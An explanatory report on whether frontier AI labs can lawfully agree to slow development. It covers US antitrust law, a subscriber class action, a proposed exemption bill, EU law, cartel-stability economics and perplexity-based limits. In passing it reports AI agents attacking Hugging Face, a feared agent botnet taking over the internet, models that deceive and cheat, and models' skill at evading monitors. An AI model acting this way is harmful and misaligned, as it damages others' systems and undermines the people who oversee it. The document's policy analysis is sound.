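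The United States can use all the methods described above, often on the same company. China's power is mainly domestic, and it has little direct influence over what OpenAI or Anthropic does. It requires developers to register chatbots before offering them to the public, and it can turn away foreign chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese officials were approving H200 imports one case at a time in August while Chinese chips took over the market. Turning away foreign chips leaves Chinese labs with less computing power now but makes them less dependent on those chips later.

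The EU influences American labs mainly as a market. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year in the EU and $250 million in a small country, and each requires safety measures that would cost $500 million. The lab will comply in the EU and leave the small country. But if the measures change the model itself, the lab may find it simplest to sell the safer version everywhere, and the small country then benefits from the EU's rule. The EU's threats are less credible than its size suggests, because it has no leading lab to replace an American one that withdraws a product. The EU has a different kind of power through ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, though the Dutch government decides on export licences and has often acted under American pressure.

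Smaller countries can lose power over AI because of decisions made elsewhere. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that the chips will end up in Chinese hands. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers based in the United States. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore wait for a licence while an American competitor fills a data centre in the same city. Malaysia can regulate that data centre, including its power and water, but has much less say over who may use its chips or how safe the models must be.

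Open-weight models offer these countries some independence, because no foreign company or government can switch off a copy they already hold. But they don't help a country get a foreign lab to spend longer testing its next model, even though an accident with that model could harm the country.

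## Whether competing labs may lawfully agree to slow down

Labs that want more time for testing could agree with one another to slow down, without waiting for a government to act. A lab that delays a release loses fewer customers if its rivals delay too. But in the United States, such an agreement may be illegal, because antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and a joint slowdown closely resembles that.

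### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had become persuaded that labs should slow down because progress had sped up sharply since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Progress had sped up mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

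Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can now study these behaviors directly. He thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he means slowing progress to allow time for safeguards and outside checks, not halting training.

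The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The agreement between labs creates the antitrust problem. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Amodei wanted the US government to mediate the labs' talks "or at least enable" them. Officials would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but they wouldn't have to take part.

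Three rivals replied the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start work.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Huamani, they argue that the essay and the replies formed an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that subscribers will get less for their money.

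Small losses could add up to a large claim. Suppose a slowdown delays an improvement by three months, and the improvement is worth $5 a month to each subscriber. Each subscriber loses $15, and a class of 10 million loses $150 million. Antitrust law triples damages, so the companies would owe $450 million, and the subscribers could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

The subscribers will probably struggle to prove that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts suggesting that rivals actually agreed, not just that they behaved alike. Amodei's essay and the three replies could be an offer and three acceptances, or just the similar opinions of four executives. The replies that Huamani reports set no speed limit, date or penalty.

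Harm may be just as hard to show. Google and OpenAI both released new models in November. The labs might have moved faster without the September statements, but nobody can observe that.

The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies, which he thinks would be dangerous in itself. The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. The law would protect such requests anyway, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together. No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December.

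### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, because almost any contract restrains somebody.

A court first asks whether the labs made an agreement. A lab that slows down on its own has not made one, so OpenAI's decisions to pause training in July and September raise no problem under section 1. If there is an agreement, the court must decide which of two tests to apply.

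Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal per se. This means the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the court won't hear evidence that it did some good.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can reply that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then try to show that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. Defendants usually win these cases, so the choice of test often decides the result.

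In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains why a joint pause might be illegal per se. An agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products has the form of an output restriction, a standard example of what the Act forbids. If every seller offers less, customers pay more for what they get, much as if the sellers had fixed the price.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily treat price fixing and output limits among competitors as illegal per se. It made an exception for the college football television plan at issue, because teams can't play in a league without agreeing on some rules, but still struck down the plan under the rule of reason. AI labs would find it harder to claim this exception, since each can build a model without the others.

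The labs might argue that a slowdown doesn't restrict output, because existing models would stay on sale. But the US government has treated slower innovation as a harm before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The companies settled, so the court never ruled on the question. The case also shows that an agreement to slow down can leave the public less safe if it delays technology that protects people.

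### Why danger is a poor defence

Even under the rule of reason, the labs might not be able to use their best argument, that competition makes AI development less safe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ethical rule against competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition gives better results, and that a court could not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition was too dangerous in one industry.

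Labs that defend an agreement to slow down by saying it prevents a race to the bottom would be making almost the same argument, since they too would be blaming competition for the danger.

Felstead thinks a court might treat AI labs more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is mainly one of scale.

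Shared safety standards would be easier to defend than a limit on progress. Labs could argue that a shared test helps competition by letting buyers compare models and trust them more. That argument is much harder to make for an agreement to improve models more slowly.

Labs may avoid cooperation that a court would allow. Felstead notes that a company's lawyers must consider years of litigation, triple damages, further class actions, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides. In an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), he suggests that fear of such lawsuits may be why OpenAI and Anthropic included only public models when they tested each other's models in 2025.

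That evidence is thin. Labs have good commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from rivals, and Altman evidently thought OpenAI could do a lot without an exemption. Antitrust law may be a serious obstacle to an agreed slowdown but only a small one to most other safety work.

### Three ways to arrange a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most developed scheme for a joint pause. Labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other labs, which would stop work on similar models. Researchers would then investigate the danger and find a way to reduce it. Work would resume when the models met agreed safety thresholds.

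Felstead compares the legal risks of several versions of the scheme, drawing on a longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

| Arrangement | What each lab promises | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate voluntary pauses | Nothing; each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each lab promises the same auditor that it will pause when the auditor's tests require it | Considerable, but easier to defend |
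| Formal agreement | The labs promise one another to pause | High; a court may find it illegal per se |

With a shared auditor, each lab signs a contract with the auditor instead of with its rivals. But if one lab's model fails, the auditor stops work at the others as well, so the separate contracts work much like a single agreement. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, but it doesn't have this role. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as people who check safety practices, report incidents and help to assess models. If both labs promised to stop work whenever METR told them to, the arrangement would be close to the shared auditor in the table.

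The features that let rival labs trust a pause also make it easier to challenge in court. To rely on a pause, a lab needs clear terms, a duty to report failed tests, a way to check that the others have stopped, and a penalty for cheating. Felstead notes that each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding would be legally safer, but labs would have less reason to keep to it.

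Even a public offer to pause raises a version of the legal problem with agreements between competing labs. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a conditional offer is much closer to proposing a deal than a unilateral pause, which involves no agreement.

In 2018, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a careful project close to AGI and to start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other developer would presumably have to accept the help. Felstead argues that carrying out the pledge might therefore create an illegal agreement to restrict output.

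### The exemption before Congress

Two existing laws come close to protecting an agreement to slow down. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but Felstead notes that it excludes agreements to restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about computer attacks without breaking antitrust law, but an agreement to delay a model isn't an exchange of information.

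Members of Congress were working on an antitrust exemption for AI months before Amodei's essay. In June, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, U.S. House, 2026). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, offered a similar amendment in the Senate on 13 July (*Congressional Record*, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the bill.

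Schiff and Banks also introduced a separate bill on 23 July, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let companies share information about serious AI security risks, such as help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that make those dangers more likely. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks.

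Both amendments would protect companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay. The separate bill goes further and expressly protects agreements to delay.

Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They wouldn't need the department's permission, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay may last. The public could not obtain the notice under freedom of information law, so subscribers might never learn that their suppliers had agreed to slow down.

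The exemption would give the companies a defence but would not stop anyone from suing them. They would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that security was their exclusive purpose. The bill defines "exclusive" as allowing no more than an insubstantial part for other purposes.

Labs could find it hard to prove that they agreed to slow down for safety rather than profit, because a slowdown would also save them money. OpenAI would save $10 billion if an agreement let it cut its planned $50 billion of spending on computing by a fifth while charging customers the same prices. The savings wouldn't necessarily be the purpose of the agreement, but a jury might wonder whether they were.

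The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The government might use the second ground if it thought a pause would let a Chinese developer catch up and build a dangerous system first.

Banks's press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and doesn't mention delays. Google, the Heritage Foundation and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety supported the bill. Some of them may want companies to share information about Chinese theft without wanting them to agree on how fast to develop AI.

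The release also describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting price fixing, market allocation and boycotts. The bill's clause on those practices, however, covers only information sharing. Labs that agreed on a delay and also fixed their prices would presumably still lose the exemption, since security would no longer be their exclusive purpose. But a court would have to apply the purpose test to reach that result, and the labs could dispute what their purpose was.

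### Who would gain from a waiver

Supporters see the antitrust exemption as a way out of the race between labs. Just Security, a legal journal, has published an argument that it would let labs take more time over safeguards without losing ground to one another, and let them act together against rivals that copy their models by training on their outputs.

Opponents think the labs would benefit most from an antitrust exemption. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to shut out competitors. The Trump administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", or building barriers to competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption the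 companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry can make AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it down. A leader gains more than its rivals from an agreement that roughly preserves each lab's position. This would be an advantage under the argument for a safe lead, provided the leader is the most careful lab.

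*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Hanley and Rao still want safety talks, and propose a different way to structure them until Washington provides real leadership.

Companies have misused safety rules to keep out competitors before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, that the resulting standard did not protect the steel makers from antitrust liability. They also had a safety argument, since burning plastic can give off toxic fumes. If three labs agreed that a fourth company's open-weight model was too dangerous to release, an outsider would find it just as hard to tell caution from self-interest.

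### Guidance or a legal duty

In *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), a business lobby's survey of antitrust experts, most respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Some thought the rule of reason could already handle genuine safety cooperation. One disagreed, citing the engineers' case, and warned that if courts accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, they would soon hear many other excuses. Another thought the government should regulate AI directly instead. The Chamber chose the experts and doesn't say how many there were, so the survey is useful for its arguments but doesn't measure expert opinion.

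The US Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work. The agencies seem not to have published them by mid-November, when the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance.

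A lab could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a specific plan. Several of the experts favoured this. A letter would suit plans to exchange test results or adopt a common standard, where the main obstacle is probably doubt about how the agencies would view them.

A Justice Department letter would do much less for an agreed slowdown. The letter tells a company what the department intends to do, but it can't stop a state attorney general or a group of subscribers from suing. The September lawsuit could have gone ahead even if every lab had held such a letter.

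Informal approval from the government offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend their scheme on the grounds that officials knew of it and tacitly approved. Labs therefore can't assume that the White House accord protects any agreement they make about pace.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already give the president a stronger tool. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase supply, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply the same protection to an agreement to slow down.

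A legal duty would avoid most of these problems. If Congress required every frontier lab to stop at a certain level of capability, the labs would be obeying a binding rule, which Felstead notes is not a conspiracy. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law of this kind, with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A capability limit that the labs agreed among themselves, as OpenAI's leaders proposed that month, would still raise the antitrust question.

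### How EU law differs

An American antitrust exemption would not free labs that sell in Europe from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly forbids agreements that limit production or technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

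But Article 101, unlike the Sherman Act, contains a written exception. Companies can defend an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is necessary and enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement between appliance makers to stop producing their least efficient washing machines. It counted the environmental benefit to society as well as buyers' lower electricity bills.

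A lab would have a better chance of getting a European authority to consider its safety argument. Under 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements, wider benefits count only if the people who gain are substantially the same as the customers who lose. An agreement to prevent a worldwide catastrophe might pass, because AI's customers would be among the victims. The labs would still have to show that no less restrictive agreement would work, which is difficult when the size of the danger is in dispute.

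## Whether a slowdown agreement among a few labs would hold

Even a lawful agreement to slow down could collapse, because each lab would gain by secretly breaking it. Companies that agree to keep prices high face the same temptation, and economists have a standard condition for when those companies resist it.

### The cartel condition

Suppose n firms share a market's profit equally, quarter after quarter. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit until the others catch it. They then stop cooperating for good, and competition cuts everyone's profit to zero. If they catch the cheat after one quarter, cooperation holds when

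d ≥ 1 − 1/n

Here d is the weight a firm puts on next quarter's profit relative to the same profit now. If d is 0.9, a dollar next quarter is worth 90 cents today. A firm has a lower d if it is impatient or doubts the market will last. The right-hand side is the other firms' share of the profit, which a firm can take by cheating. With three firms that share is two-thirds, so d must be at least 0.67 for the agreement to hold. With six firms d must be at least 0.83, because an honest firm earns only a sixth of the profit and has more to gain by cheating.

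If detection takes T quarters, the cheat keeps the whole profit for longer and the condition becomes

d^T ≥ 1 − 1/n

With three firms and four quarters, d must reach about 0.90.

| Firms | Lowest d if caught after one quarter | Lowest d if caught after four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A slowdown agreement is easier to sustain when there are fewer firms and when they detect cheating quickly. Six firms that detect cheating within a quarter need slightly less patience to sustain an agreement than two firms that take a year.

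An agreement is easiest to sustain when the firms have equal shares of the profit. A firm with a smaller share gains more by cheating, so one with 10 per cent of the profit needs a discount factor (d) of at least 0.90 to keep to the agreement, even if the others would catch it cheating after one quarter. The firm with the smallest share is therefore the most likely to break the agreement.

Unlike a firm in this model, an AI lab that cheated wouldn't take the whole market at once, since many customers rely on one developer and switch slowly. This makes an agreement easier to keep. But the punishment for cheating would also be milder than in the model, because labs that gave up on a slowdown would go back to racing. If each of three labs could still earn a fifth of the original total profit in that race, d would have to reach 0.83 instead of 0.67.

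### If one breakthrough ends the race

The larger doubt is whether the other labs could still punish a lab that cheated. That lab might build AI that improves itself so quickly that its rivals never catch up.

Suppose three labs split $1 billion of profit equally each quarter, and the quarterly discount factor d is 0.97. The future profit of a lab that keeps the agreement is worth about $11.1 billion today. A lab that cheats and takes the whole market's profit until rivals catch it a year later gets $3.8 billion, so it does better to keep the agreement. But the whole market's profit after that year is worth $29.5 billion today, so the lab does better to cheat if doing so brings a one-in-four chance of keeping all of it.

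Quick detection helps here too. If the rivals could catch and stop the cheating lab after one quarter, its chance of making the breakthrough would have to be about 31 per cent, and it would have only three months to do so.

Fear of a disaster could also deter the labs from breaking the agreement, though Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this works less well when they can hide their progress. However, labs are most likely to want a slowdown when they think a decisive breakthrough is near, which is also when they would gain the most from cheating.

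### Who would join

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX publicly supported Amodei's September proposals, but this committed them to very little. Staff had shown support earlier. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that 1,293 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 30 July. This open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic then backed it as companies. The signers wanted a slowdown that outsiders could verify, and noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down first.

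Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, according to Fortune (2026), but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes an agreement. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," he said in an interview quoted in Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He thinks each lab should take whatever time it needs. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security, without asking rivals to do the same.

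Zuckerberg's main argument against an industry-wide slowdown is that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Pressure from customers does little to protect people who aren't customers. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, took a similar view and said that companies with safe products should "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells chips to all the competing companies, so it would lose sales in a slowdown.

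The three leading labs could probably start a slowdown without Meta, since its models are less advanced than theirs. But Meta has enough computing power to catch up, so they couldn't ignore it for long.

### How much time outsiders would allow

No leading Chinese developer seems to have offered to join either. Cheng (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that Amodei would leave that problem to diplomacy between governments, "to the extent this is possible".

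The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the leaders by about six months. If their developers keep up their pace while the leading labs work at half speed, they will catch up in a year. The leaders will make six months' worth of progress in that year, which gives them six extra months for safety work. If the leaders stop completely, the others will catch up in six months, so the leaders again gain six months. Since they can't gain more time than their lead without falling behind, they can't get the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

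The calculation is too pessimistic if followers depend on the leaders. Chinese developers learn from the leading models' answers and published methods, so they might slow down too. If they fell to three-quarters of their usual pace while the leaders worked at half speed, they would need two years to catch up, and the leaders would gain an extra year. The lead may also be longer than six months, because labs keep some of their best models private.

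The agreement would come under strain even before companies outside it caught up. Open-weight models already cost far less, and customers would find them more attractive each month that the leading models didn't improve. The members would lose sales to companies they couldn't punish.

### Detecting a breach

Control of computing power could help labs check on one another. Only a few companies supply the best chips, and cloud companies know how much computing each customer uses. Some labs rent computing from rivals, as Anthropic does from SpaceX. Evaluators inside a lab could compare its usage records with what it had declared. If such checks cut the time to detect a violation from a year to three months, three labs would need a d of 0.67 instead of 0.90 to sustain the agreement.

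However, chip counts alone would not show whether a lab is training a new model, because it can use the same chips to serve customers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's 2025 transparency law uses that figure to define a frontier model.

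If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of about 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Anthropic had access to the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could have hidden such a run using less than 3 per cent of its capacity. Limits on a lab's total research computing might work better than limits on single runs, since labs also need many chips for experiments.

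Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing a lab spends on making models more capable, while leaving it free to use the rest for safety research or customers. Labs would then be tempted to relabel work. For example, a lab could describe training a better coding model as product development. They would therefore count doubtful cases as capability work, though they would ignore activities that use little computing. The most robust rule would count everything a lab does, but that would also restrict its safety research.

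Inspectors could also raise false alarms. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that when firms can't observe one another's conduct directly, bad luck can set off a price war even if nobody has cheated. Similarly, a lab that suddenly improves may have broken the agreement or may have found a better method. If each of three labs has an independent 10 per cent chance a year of improving suddenly without cheating, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 27 per cent. Labs that retaliated against every sudden improvement would soon be racing again.

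### A limit based on perplexity

The labs would also have to agree on what to limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

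Their suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

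OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects the next important gains in ability at 0.68 to 0.70. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 between the first two points and would be about 2.0 at the third.

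A limit on loss has advantages. A lab can watch loss fall during pretraining and stop before the model is finished. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also stayed useful while many tests became too easy. A limit on loss would catch a lab that made progress through better methods instead of more chips, which a limit on computing power would miss.

### Kaplan's reply

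Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offers to work on shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but argues that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

One objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compares OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

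| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around pretraining could miss progress made in other ways.

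Kaplan also thinks labs could cheat easily. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. In the cartel model, nobody would detect this breach, so T is very large and almost no lab would be patient enough to comply.

Even an honest lab might respond to the limit in a dangerous way. If it couldn't improve pretraining, it would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. Labs could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

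The labs' figures aren't comparable either, because each lab uses its own code and its own way of dividing text into tokens. An auditor could fix much of this by testing every model on the same secret text and scoring it per character. A lab could still deliberately worsen its score, and the test wouldn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

Kaplan would therefore also track finished models' overall ability, their skill at evading monitors and how much they speed up AI research. This would be harder to game but easier to dispute. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Using several measures also gives each lab an incentive to favour the one on which its rivals would reach the limit first.

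Rather than rely on promises indefinitely, Pachocki called in September for mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. An outside penalty would strengthen an agreement where the cartel condition is weakest, because it wouldn't depend on rivals being able to catch up.

### When a safety agreement becomes a cartel

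A slowdown agreement that worked well would give the labs much of what a price cartel needs, including regular meetings, knowledge of one another's plans and a reliable way to catch cheating. Customers would also pay more, even if the labs never discussed prices. If the price of a given AI capability normally halves every year and a slowdown stretches that to two years, a customer who pays $100 today would pay about $71 for the same capability next year instead of $50.

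In *Collusion through Joint R&D* (2014), Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts found evidence that large networks of American research ventures between direct competitors led those companies to collude over their products. Ventures between companies that didn't compete seemed to make the companies more efficient.

Price fixing would be hard to sustain in AI because cheap open-weight models limit what the leading labs can charge. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that the labs would form a lasting cartel like OPEC, since technology executives are so used to fierce competition.

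The greater danger is that the agreement could shut out newcomers. A slowdown lasts longer if it binds the companies that might catch up, so careful labs have a good safety reason to want rules for everyone. A cartel would want the same rules, because outsiders limit its profits. A small developer that can't afford the required audits would leave the market whichever motive was behind the rules.

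The design of an agreement can reduce this risk. Labs could report test results and computing use to an independent auditor instead of to one another, and keep prices and customers out of the talks. The agreement could be open to any developer on the same terms, with an exemption for those whose models are below a certain capability. A limit could end automatically once monitoring reached an agreed standard, as judged by someone other than the labs.
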